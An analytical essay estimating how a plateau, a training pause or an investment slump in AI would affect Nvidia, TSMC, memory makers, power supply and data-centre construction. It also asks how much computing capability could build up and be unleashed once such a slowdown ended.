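If AI capabilities plateaued, demand could fall well short of expectations before Nvidia sold fewer chips. Meeting its customers' forecast demand would double Nvidia's revenue next year, but the company expects to grow only about 70 percent because it cannot get enough parts. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) puts the supply shortfall at roughly $100 billion. If customers wanted 15 percent less than they forecast, Nvidia could still sell everything it made. Some forecasts may be inflated, however, because customers have a reason to ask for more than they need during a shortage.

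An investment slump would be more serious, because much of the demand for chips depends on investors. Nvidia told analysts that venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70 percent of such money goes on computing. At that rate, computing would receive about $280 billion of it. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, and it expects developers that need its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business next year. These customers would be in trouble first, and Nvidia would lose sales while its investments in them lost value. A training pause could have a similar but milder effect if investors held back while existing services kept earning money.

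Even so, AI spending would have to fall very far to stop Nvidia from developing chips. If data-centre sales halved, its quarterly revenue would be about $62 billion, which is more than its revenue of $57.0 billion a year earlier. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after paying for the products it sells, so revenue of $12.3 billion would cover its operating expenses, which are mostly research and were $9.2 billion in the October quarter. Edge Computing brings in $8.2 billion of revenue, so data-centre sales could drop by 96 percent before Nvidia failed to cover those expenses. Prices would fall in a real slump, but if Nvidia kept only 50 percent of its revenue, data-centre sales could still drop by about 90 percent.

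This calculation leaves out what Nvidia has already promised to buy. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives a total of $540 billion including commitments to customers. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists up to $105 billion of credit support for one OpenAI campus in Ohio.

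At the lower break-even point, with prices down and data-centre sales off by 90 percent, Nvidia would need only about $9 billion of supplies a quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion of supply commitments would last more than ten years. Nvidia would have to cancel or renegotiate most of them, passing much of the loss to TSMC and the memory makers. It can usually reschedule some orders, but it can lose a lot of money on products it has ordered and no longer needs. In early 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, an AI chip designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations.

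TSMC is exposed to a fall in AI demand because of its spending on factories. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on equipment and buildings that year, compared with $29.8 billion in 2024. A factory takes years to build and many more to earn back its cost, so TSMC must commit the money long before it knows what customers will want.

Share prices can fall well before sales do. On 15 October 2026 TSMC reported a record quarterly profit, but Taiwan's stock market fell 3.41 percent the same day, led by technology shares, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). One day's fall is weak evidence of a slowdown, and Nvidia was still adding to its supply commitments that quarter. Lower share prices do little direct harm to Nvidia and TSMC, which pay for most of their investment out of profits. Customers that need to raise money to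 buy chips are more vulnerable.

### What other customers would pay for

If AI spending disappeared completely, which is more extreme than any likely slump, and took a quarter of Nvidia's Edge Computing sales with it, about $25 billion a year in sales would remain. That is slightly less than Nvidia's total revenue of $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023, the last year before the AI boom. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research that year and launched the H100 and the RTX 4090, then its best gaming card.

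Gamers and workstation users could therefore probably pay for Nvidia's research at around its fiscal 2023 level, about a quarter of the current rate. The number of engineers might fall by less, because Nvidia could first cut spending on computing infrastructure, which it reports was the main reason its research spending rose by 64 percent in a year. New GPUs would probably arrive about every two years, as GeForce generations mostly have, instead of every year as Nvidia's data-centre chips now do.

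Other companies would also keep designing chips. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek compete to make phones faster without draining the battery, and AMD designs processors for PCs and consoles. Cars would contribute much less revenue. Nvidia took in $2.3 billion from them in fiscal 2026, and most chips in a car are cheap ones made on old nodes.

If AI demand fell, ordinary cloud services, such as storing files and running company databases, would still need servers. Five of the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) invested a total of about $160 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, including Amazon's spending on warehouses. Nvidia expects the top five cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A return to the 2022 level would be a huge fall but would still leave a large market for server processors and memory.

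TSMC's customers outside AI look strong. The company expected 2026 revenue to grow by nearly 30 percent, to about $160 billion. If AI provided 40 percent of that, other customers would still bring in about $95 billion, slightly more than TSMC's total revenue in 2024. TSMC has recently put about a third of its revenue into capital spending. At that rate, $95 billion would support about $32 billion a year, well below its 2026 plan but more than it spent in 2024.

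TSMC might not need to spend that much, because some of the money buys extra capacity on existing nodes, and it would have plenty of that after a slump. The cost of a new node is harder to avoid. A large two-nanometre factory costs about $20 billion to $30 billion. Spending of $32 billion a year could pay for one over several years, along with other work.

New nodes would therefore probably continue, but more slowly. TSMC began producing 7, 5 and 3-nanometre chips in 2018, 2020 and late 2022, and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, so the gap between nodes had already grown to about three years while AI demand was strong. Without AI, another year's delay per node seems plausible, because phone users can get by with last year's phone and TSMC would have idle factories to fill. TSMC's A16 process, which delivers power through the back of the chip and mainly suits large data-centre chips, would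 lose its best customers. Thompson and Spanuth's argument about large customers moving to specialised chips applies more to chip designs than to factories, because Apple and Nvidia want different chips but can use the same nodes.

If AI demand fell, sales of high-bandwidth memory would drop the most. Phones, PCs and games don't need it, and scientific supercomputers are too small a market to pay for a new generation every couple of years. Memory makers could switch much of the factory space back to ordinary memory, but they would have little use for the equipment that stacks the chips. The extra supply would make ordinary memory cheap, at least for a while.

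Cheap memory would help phone and PC makers but discourage investment in better memory. When demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, Micron cut its capital spending by about 40 percent in a year, and SK Hynix cut its by more than half. After an AI slump, the memory makers would have far more spare capacity than they had then. Development of ordinary memory would continue because a billion phones a year still need it, but it could easily fall a year or two behind.

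### Whether gaming chips would still suit AI

If games again became the main reason to design GPUs, arithmetic precision would be one of the smaller obstacles to training large AI models on them. Steinkraus and colleagues found in 2005 that a gaming card's 24-bit numbers were too imprecise for training. Developers have since learned to do most of the multiplications in 16 or even 8 bits, as long as the chip keeps the running totals in a more precise format. They often run finished models in 4 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at once.

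Games now use the same kind of low-precision arithmetic to sharpen low-resolution images, which is faster than calculating every pixel. Nvidia has announced a new version of this feature, DLSS 4.5, and promotes its gaming cards for running language models on PCs. Players would probably keep paying for circuits that do this arithmetic even if nobody trained a large model for years.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, and its B200, a data-centre GPU announced in 2024, belong to the same generation of designs but differ in their memory and connections.

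| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit calculations per second, with 32-bit totals | 210 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Memory | 32 gigabytes | 192 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 1.8 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Connection to other chips, both directions together | 0.13 terabytes a second | 1.8 terabytes a second |
| Price at launch | $1,999 | roughly $30,000 to $40,000 |

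At these prices, the gaming card does more arithmetic per dollar. It would do still more if Nvidia didn't limit GeForce cards to half speed when they keep totals in 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. The gaming card also has more memory per dollar, but less on each card. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form, so running it would take at least sixteen RTX 5090s or three B200s. Training it would take several times as much memory.

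Matching the arithmetic of eight B200s would take about 86 RTX 5090s, and slow connections make it hard to use so many cards together. If the cards shared the work of one layer with 800 million parameters, on a passage of about 4,000 tokens, they could do the arithmetic in about 0.4 milliseconds. But each card would have only part of the answer, and combining the parts would take about 4 milliseconds over the ordinary connection in a PC. Eight B200s could combine theirs in about 0.3 milliseconds. Developers can divide the work in ways that require less communication, so the real delay would be smaller, but they would have to redesign much of their training software to do so.

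Gamers have no reason to pay for faster links between chips. Nvidia used to put a connector on its best GeForce cards for joining two together, but few gamers bought two, and Nvidia dropped the connector in 2022. Engineers would still know how to build fast links after a slump, but somebody would have to pay to include them in each new chip, most likely scientific computing.

US export controls are good evidence that gaming cards have some value for AI. In October 2023 the US government extended its limits on selling advanced chips to China. A chip's score under the rules is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 5,280, above the limit of 4,800 for chips that are not meant for data centres. Nvidia then made a slower version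 for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of the RTX 5090 for China with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a memory speed of 1,344 gigabytes a second. A few months earlier, the US government had reportedly begun requiring export licences for chips that could reach 1,400. American officials evidently consider the best gaming cards to be AI hardware, but they treat them differently from data-centre chips, which can need a licence at much lower performance scores.

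Chinese buyers seem to find gaming cards useful once somebody has altered them. According to press reports, workshops in China moved the chips from RTX 4090s onto new boards that fit into servers, in some cases with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. They did this because export rules had made better chips hard to get. Developers elsewhere might do something similar after a long slump, if gaming cards had kept improving and nobody had designed a new data-centre GPU for years.

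## Whether power and data centre sites would keep being built

Chips from any source need a building and electricity. Most of the world's new electricity supply is for customers outside AI. Power plants and long-distance lines serve everyone on a grid. A grid connection and the building it supplies are tied to one site, but a different tenant can take them over. The equipment inside serves whoever rents the computers, and it wears out much sooner.

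| | Time to build or buy | Typical life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large gas power plant | 2 to 3 years, historically up to 6 | 30 to 40 years |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 years in China, 9 worldwide | 60 years or more |
| Long-distance power line | 4 to 8 years in rich countries | 40 years or more |
| Large new grid connection in the US | 3 to 7 years | 30 years or more |
| Data centre building | 1 to 2 years, up to 3 for the largest | 20 years or more, less for the cooling |
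| Chips | about half a year | about 5 years |

The build times for power plants, data centres and chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its estimate of two to three years for a power plant assumes that AI companies can pay to avoid some of the usual delays, which looks optimistic now that gas turbines are scarce. The reactor times are averages for 2012 to 2021 from the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026).

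A new gas plant costs perhaps $2.5 million per megawatt, or about 6 percent of the roughly $40 million per megawatt that an AI data centre and its chips cost. A company that needs to cut spending therefore saves little by giving up its power supply, and could wait years to get it back.

### Where the growth in demand comes from

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects in its November 2026 World Energy Outlook that they will use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's report on the Outlook attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI, which would be about 390 terawatt-hours.

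Data centres account for a small part of the forecast growth in electricity use. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the world will use 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 28,200 in 2025. Data centres would account for a little under a tenth of that increase, and AI alone for about 7 percent. Transport, mainly electric cars, would account for slightly more than a tenth, cooling and heat pumps together for roughly 15 percent, and other uses in homes, shops and offices for about 25 percent. Industry, farming and everything else would make up the remaining 40 percent or so.

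If AI's electricity use stopped growing today, world demand would still rise by about 3.3 percent a year, instead of 3.6 percent. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* examined share prices since ChatGPT's release and found no sign that investors expected AI to benefit the energy sector as a whole, though they did expect it to benefit makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and some nuclear companies.

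Governments also have a new reason to electrify, which an AI slump would not change. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate site Carbon Brief, that the loss of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz has led many countries to treat electrification as a way to depend less on imported fuel.

### The United States and China

In the United States, AI makes up a much larger share of the growth. The IEA expects American electricity use to rise by more than 420 terawatt-hours by 2030, and data centres to account for about half of that increase. Without them, demand would grow by about 1 percent a year instead of nearly 2. The other half also depends slightly on AI, because it includes new semiconductor factories.

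| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in electricity use, 2025 to 2030 | over 420 terawatt-hours | about 2,600 terawatt-hours |
| Data centres' share of that growth | about 50% | about 7% |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 gigawatts | 543 gigawatts |

(China's 7 percent share combines this forecast with an earlier IEA projection that its data centres would add about 175 terawatt-hours.)

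China's electricity use should grow by an average of 520 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Industry is the main reason over the whole period, although services and households led the growth in 2025 (S&P Global, *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*, 2026). China added its fourth terawatt of generating capacity in less than two years (Aris, *China becomes first country to pass 4TW of power generation capacity*, 2026). It now has about 1.7 times as much capacity as the European Union and the United States combined.

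Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's additions, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. Of the 543 gigawatts, 315 were solar and 119 wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). But the United States is adding the same kinds of equipment. Developers there planned a record 86 gigawatts for 2026, of which 51 percent was solar, 28 percent batteries and 14 percent wind, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That leaves about six gigawatts for gas and everything else, and the batteries only store electricity.

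China may already be building more generating capacity than it needs. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that capacity grew 10.9 percent in the year to October 2026, while the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Solar and wind farms run for fewer hours than coal plants, so their growing share lowers the average. At typical running hours for each kind of plant, their growth explains only about a third of the fall, and most of the rest probably reflects spare capacity.

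After a slump, Chinese AI developers would probably have plenty of electricity, because growing demand from other customers would have paid for new supply. They would still need advanced chips, which US export rules restrict. American developers would have less new power supply and would rely more on what the AI industry had built before the slump.

### Planned projects

The forecast growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030 equals a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Decisions on a few dozen of these projects could therefore change the forecast substantially.

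Many of those decisions are still easy to reverse. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps, checking what each step earns before paying for the next, because they don't want to spend a trillion dollars and then learn that it was too much. The IEA says that technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centres from their own funds, so construction depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

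Developers have been dropping projects even during the boom. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that projects worth $130 billion were cancelled or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. The lower third-quarter figure does not show a decline in cancellations, because the first-quarter figure includes delays. Caixin's *美国数据中心股持续遭抛售 下半年20余个项目被取消* (2026) counted more than 20 American projects cancelled between July and early November.

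These cancellations are weak evidence that a slump has begun, because local opposition stopped some of the projects and developers often propose more sites than they mean to build. Construction is also still starting on a large scale. According to a notice in Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the firm was tracking $160 billion of American data centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

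Utilities have tried to identify serious projects by asking for commitments. Since 2025, new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's area have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the grid capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Connection requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the rule took effect. Virginia's regulator has approved 14-year contracts, starting in 2027, for large customers of Dominion, the state's biggest utility. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the line capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserve.

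In a slump, these contracts would keep money coming in for power lines and plants that data centres had stopped using. They would also give AI companies a reason to keep a connection or find someone to take it over. But a bankrupt company may not pay, so utilities usually ask customers with poor credit for collateral.

### Orders for turbines and transformers

Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, ended the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations and was planning to make about 20 gigawatts a year. If customers cancelled a quarter of those orders and reservations, the factories would still have about three years of work. Utilities still in the queue would get their turbines sooner.

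The turbine makers remember the last boom, around 2000, when American companies built more gas plants than demand could support. The plant owners Mirant, NRG and Calpine went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005, and turbine orders collapsed and stayed low for years. Investors lost money, but the plants remained useful, as did the conduits left by the telecoms boom. Other owners eventually ran the plants more, and the most efficient kind went from about 40 percent of capacity in 2008 to 57 percent in 2022.

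Large transformers are even easier to redirect. In 2025, buyers in the United States were waiting more than two years for one, and solar farms, factories and utilities replacing old equipment all need them. A transformer ordered for a cancelled data centre can go to another customer if its voltage and size meet that customer's needs.

Gas plants built beside data centres are a greater risk. Developers are planning them, mainly in the United States, to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of them worldwide by 2030. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare capacity for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so its owner must install 30 to 70 percent more than it uses. If the data centre closes, the plant has no other customer until someone builds a power line to it, although the owner could move the smaller turbines. Only about a fifth of the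 American projects had started clearing land or building by early 2026, so a slump soon would stop many of them before construction began.

### Half-built and running data centres

Suppose demand falls after a landlord has spent half of the $10 million per megawatt that a data centre costs. Stopping would not recover that money, and borrowing the other $5 million at 7.75 percent over 20 years would cost about $500,000 a year. Recent leases earn around $2 million a year per megawatt after operating costs, so finishing the building would still make sense if rents fell by almost three quarters.

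But someone still has to lend the second half, and a tenant has to fill the building with $30 million of chips. Many projects would probably end up as finished or nearly finished halls with power but no computers. These halls could be some of the most valuable things left after a slump, because getting a grid connection takes years, while buying chips takes months. The IEA notes that even in good times, data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and fill up gradually.

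Some large power projects have done much worse. In the 1970s, a group of public utilities in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. Demand growth slowed, costs rose, and the group finished only one reactor, which still runs. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. A half-built reactor can take another decade to finish and has no other use, whereas a data centre shell needs perhaps another year and can house ordinary cloud servers.

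Most data centres already operating would keep running through a slowdown. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of electricity costs about $525,000 a year, while the equipment it powers, at $30 million with a five-year life, costs $6 million a year. The owner has already paid for the equipment, so switching it off would save only the running costs. Even allowing for staff, repairs and cooling, the price of computing could fall by more than four fifths before switching the chips off saved money. But owners would stop replacing chips that failed or became outdated, so the buildings would empty over several years.

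A plateau or a pause would have a less certain effect. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text answer. If models stopped improving, efficiency gains might catch up with growth in demand and leave some sites with more power than they need.

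### Going back to Bitcoin mining

Former bitcoin mining sites could return to mining as the obvious alternative to AI hosting. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* reports that in late May 2026 a miner earned $35.88 a day for every quadrillion guesses a second. Fidelity, an investment company, estimated that this figure would have to reach $60 to $70 to match AI hosting. If competition among miners stayed the same, that would require a bitcoin price of about $122,000 to $142,000. If a fifth of all mining power left the network, $98,000 to $114,000 would be enough.

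Those are the prices at which mining could outbid AI during a boom. In a slump the owner might have no AI tenant to turn away, and mining would only need to cover its own costs. Fidelity assumed machines that use 20 joules per trillion guesses, so a quadrillion guesses a second takes 20 kilowatts, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day. At four cents each, that costs $19.20. CryptoSlate's figures imply a bitcoin price of about $73,000, so the break-even price is

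$73,000 × 19.20 / 35.88 ≈ $39,000

which is close to what Riot spent to produce a bitcoin in the third quarter, excluding its machines. An owner who has already sold the machines needs more. If new ones cost $1 million per megawatt and last three years, they add about $18 a day.

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Bitcoin price to run machines already owned | Bitcoin price to buy new machines |
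| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cents | $39,000 | $76,000 |
| 6 cents | $59,000 | $96,000 |
| 8 cents | $78,000 | $115,000 |

At the third quarter's average bitcoin price of about $71,000, a site with cheap power and machines in storage would go back to mining, but one that had to buy new machines probably would not. Cheap second-hand machines could make it worthwhile for the second site to return. The next halving of Bitcoin's block reward, due in 2028, would double every price in the table unless other miners dropped out. Each site that returned would reduce what the others earned. An AI slump might also lower the bitcoin price, since some investors put money into both AI and bitcoin.

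Leases and debt are further obstacles. A landlord cannot mine with power that a tenant is still paying for under a long lease. If the tenant defaults, the landlord may owe about $1 million a year per megawatt for a new data centre, while mining at May's prices, with electricity at four cents a kilowatt-hour, would leave about $300,000 after electricity. The landlord could easily go bankrupt, and a buyer who paid little for the site might then mine there, which would keep the connection in use until AI companies wanted it again.

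### Local votes against data centres

American voters may limit new sites whatever happens to AI spending. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local data centre measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. TechRadar cites a survey in which 59 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

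The places that voted are a tiny share of American towns and counties, so developers can still build elsewhere. But data centres were already an issue in those places, often because a developer had found suitable land and power there. Caixin adds that the Democrats' gains in Congress and in several governors' races make future construction more uncertain.

A slump would remove some of the reasons for these restrictions but would not repeal them. Towns that lost construction jobs and tax revenue might become friendlier to developers, but councils would have little reason to revisit the rules while nobody was proposing to build. Developers returning after several years could find that electricity was easier to get but building permission was still as hard to obtain. Buildings that already had both, even empty ones, would be worth more.

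## How large the jump after a slowdown could be

After a slowdown, AI developers might find cheaper chips, idle factories and empty buildings with power. Some opponents of a pause expect AI would then catch up quickly with where it would have been, which would leave safety researchers less time with each new model than they would have had without it. Other people expect a pause to slow the suppliers along with the developers, leaving much less to catch up with.

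### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

In AI Impacts' 2023 *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger found no good example of a technology that followed a steady trend, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because its main input had kept improving. He checked 135 entries in a database of technology costs and 21 case studies of technical progress, several hundred graphs in all.

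The closest example was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939, when the Second World War redirected industry, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very fast for two years before stalling again just below its old trend.

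Racing teams bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers lost almost no business when the teams stopped. Heninger points out that AI is a major customer for GPUs and the only customer for Google's AI chips, and he expects both would improve more slowly if AI stopped. His argument is stronger now that data centres provide 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which makes AI a main customer for GPUs, as airlines are for jet engines.

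Heninger's other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical fibre stalled and then caught up with its trend, but the cause was technical, since the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. The United States made alcohol legal again in 1933, after 13 years in which industry in general had become more efficient. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

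Probably only a few of the technologies in the several hundred graphs stopped for an outside reason and then restarted without restrictions, and only those can show whether catch-up growth happens. The search also leaves out neural networks before 2012, because researchers had neglected them by choice. The search is therefore weak evidence that catch-up growth does not happen, and better evidence that governments rarely impose a ban and then lift it completely. Biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with strict guidelines, and the rules today are still tighter than before the pause. Heninger adds that investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and that students are slower to come back.

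### Whether suppliers would keep going

Other sceptics extend Heninger's point to every input. If AI companies stopped their largest training runs, Nvidia would have less reason to design better chips, TSMC less reason to build factories, and fewer people would train as AI researchers. Developers would face several shortages when they restarted, and a surplus of one input would not make up for a shortage of another.

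Gaming now brings in only about 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so chips would improve more slowly if gaming sales had to fund their development. People who expect that development to continue through a slowdown usually point to those sales, an argument that held in 2008, and to the continued use of existing models.

The part about existing models is more convincing. It holds in a plateau or a training pause, but not in an investment slump. It is unclear how many new chips users of those models would pay for, because AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power.

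Both sides also tend to leave out how long the pause lasts. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, and TSMC plans its factories years ahead. A one-year pause would therefore hardly affect the chips on sale when it ended, but a five-year pause could affect them a lot.

### How fast chips get cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled about every two years.

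Progress has been faster lately. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that computation per dollar of AI chips grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Computation per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The older estimate is probably a better guide to a slowdown in which AI companies spend less, because gamers paid for most GPU development in the years it covers. The newer estimate covers a boom in which AI companies paid for a new data-centre chip every year.

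Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together, these trends imply that performance per dollar doubled about every

1 / (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) ≈ 2.0 years

Memory size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so by the same calculation they took about ten years to double per dollar. Five years at these rates would make arithmetic more than five times cheaper but memory speed only about 1.4 times cheaper. Running a large model depends heavily on memory speed, so the usual price-performance figures probably overstate how much cheaper it would become to run one.

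Chips can also become cheaper without becoming better. If a slump reduced Nvidia's gross margin from about 75 percent to 50 percent, its prices would halve.

Multiplying optimistic guesses easily produces an alarming number. If each new generation of gaming card runs AI models four times as well as the last, and three generations arrive during a three-year pause, hardware improves by a factor of 64. If better software contributes another factor of 64 and training budgets double every year, the first training run after the pause is effectively about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

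But GeForce generations arrive about every two years. At 49 percent a year for hardware and threefold a year for software, hardware would improve about 3.3-fold and software 27-fold over three years. With the same growth in budgets, the total gain would be roughly 700-fold. Three years without a pause, with training compute growing fourfold a year and the same software gains, would have produced a gain of about 1,700-fold. Even with generous assumptions about money and software, AI would be less advanced after the pause than it would have been without one.

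### A five-year stall

In the simplest case, only the price of hardware changes. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a developer with its old budget could buy four times as much computation after five years. Training compute that doubled every six months would have grown about 1,000-fold in that time. A fourfold gain is two of those doublings, so the developer would recover one of the five years of normal growth. If computation per dollar instead grew at its recent rate of 49 percent a year, the gain would be 7.3-fold, and the developer would recover about 17 months.

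But normal growth may not continue at that rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it could be running a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030. Allowing for the extra planning time, Epoch AI expects such a cluster in roughly 2035.

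That later date implies that the equipment's value would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average. If hardware also became 1.3 times cheaper each year, computing power would roughly double annually, or grow 32-fold in five years. Chips that were four times cheaper would produce the same size of jump, but the gap to close would be smaller, so the jump would recover two of the five missing years.

AI developers could also take over capacity that other people use. If AI uses a share s of the suitable capacity, switching all the rest to AI multiplies its computing power by at most 1/s.

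| AI's share of suitable capacity | Largest possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent, for illustration | 1,000 times |
| 40 percent, roughly AI's share of TSMC's revenue in late 2026 | 2.5 times |
| Two thirds, for illustration | 1.5 times |
| 93 percent, data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue | 1.1 times |

Neural networks have moved from near the top of this table around 2012 to near the bottom now. The TSMC row is also about future production, because a factory that makes phone chips today would need new orders, months of work and a supply of high-bandwidth memory before it could produce anything for AI.

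Phones and home computers might add a little more. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses the risk that somebody could secretly gather hardware equal to 5 to 10 percent of all the consumer devices of 2026. Slow connections would make this hardware very awkward to use for training. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, nevertheless suggests that governments should act if consumer hardware production seems likely to double. They could limit production with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI.

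Old chips also go out of use. If owners retire 20 percent of those remaining each year, about a third are left after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 20 percent is an assumption, based on the usual estimate that a data-centre chip lasts about five years. If owners retired only 10 percent a year, 59 percent would be left. Owners would probably keep chips longer in a slump, since a chip becomes outdated only when something better is available.

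### The three kinds of slowdown compared

The effect of retirement depends on how many new chips AI companies keep buying. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that one year's purchases make up most of the stock, since chips sold in 2025 had about 70 percent of the computing power of all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

Let the stock at the start of a slowdown be 100, and the previous year's purchases 70. If companies then spend a fraction f of what they used to, and a dollar buys p times as much computation each year, the stock after five years is

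100 × 0.8⁵ + 70f × (0.8⁴p + 0.8³p² + 0.8²p³ + 0.8p⁴ + p⁵)

The first term is what remains of the old chips. The second term covers each year's purchases, which are better than the previous year's but have had some time to wear out.

The table applies this to each kind of slowdown. The first two rows are guesses, which assume that spending falls furthest and chips improve most slowly in a slump. The table also uses Gan's illustrative assumption that, at the start, half of all computing power goes to capability research, including training.

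| | Capability plateau | Training pause | Investment slump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed yearly spending on AI chips | As before | Half | One tenth |
| Assumed growth in computation per dollar | 49% a year | 32% a year | 19% a year |
| Computation per dollar after five years | 7.3 times | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| Computing power of AI's chips after five years | 11 times | 3.6 times | 0.8 times |
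| Capability research, if every AI chip moved to it | 22 times | 7 times | 1.5 times |
| Time that would have taken at the old growth rate | 27 months | 17 months | 4 months |

In a plateau or a pause, the largest reserve of chips for AI research would be those the AI industry had been using to serve customers. Moving all of them to research would double its computing power. Taking every gaming card would add about a tenth, so gamers would have paid for little of the reserve.

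Developers would not move every chip to research, because doing so would lose them their customers and because some of the chips would be in small data centres that are awkward to combine for one training run. If they went back to using half of their computing power for research, the gains would be 11-fold in a plateau and 3.6-fold in a pause. If chip purchases did not fall at all in a pause, the stock of chips would grow about sevenfold instead of 3.6-fold.

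In a slump, by contrast, the stock shrinks. The reserve would consist of better chip designs, idle factories and data halls with power, and developers would need money to use any of it. If spending returned to its old level, one year's purchases would raise the stock to about 2.3 times its pre-slump level. Customers outside AI matter most in this case, because without them nobody would have paid for the better designs.

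### From computing power to capability

More computing power produces only part of its gain in ability immediately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of task an AI agent can complete as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Larger training runs help at once, but algorithms improve only as researchers run experiments, so the gain from better algorithms arrives later.

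The paper estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the combined growth was 14-fold a year. A sevenfold jump in computing power after a pause would then be worth about nine months of normal progress at first. The other eight of the 17 months would come later, as experiments produced better algorithms. The immediate gain would be about 14 months of progress for the plateau in the table and about two months for the slump.

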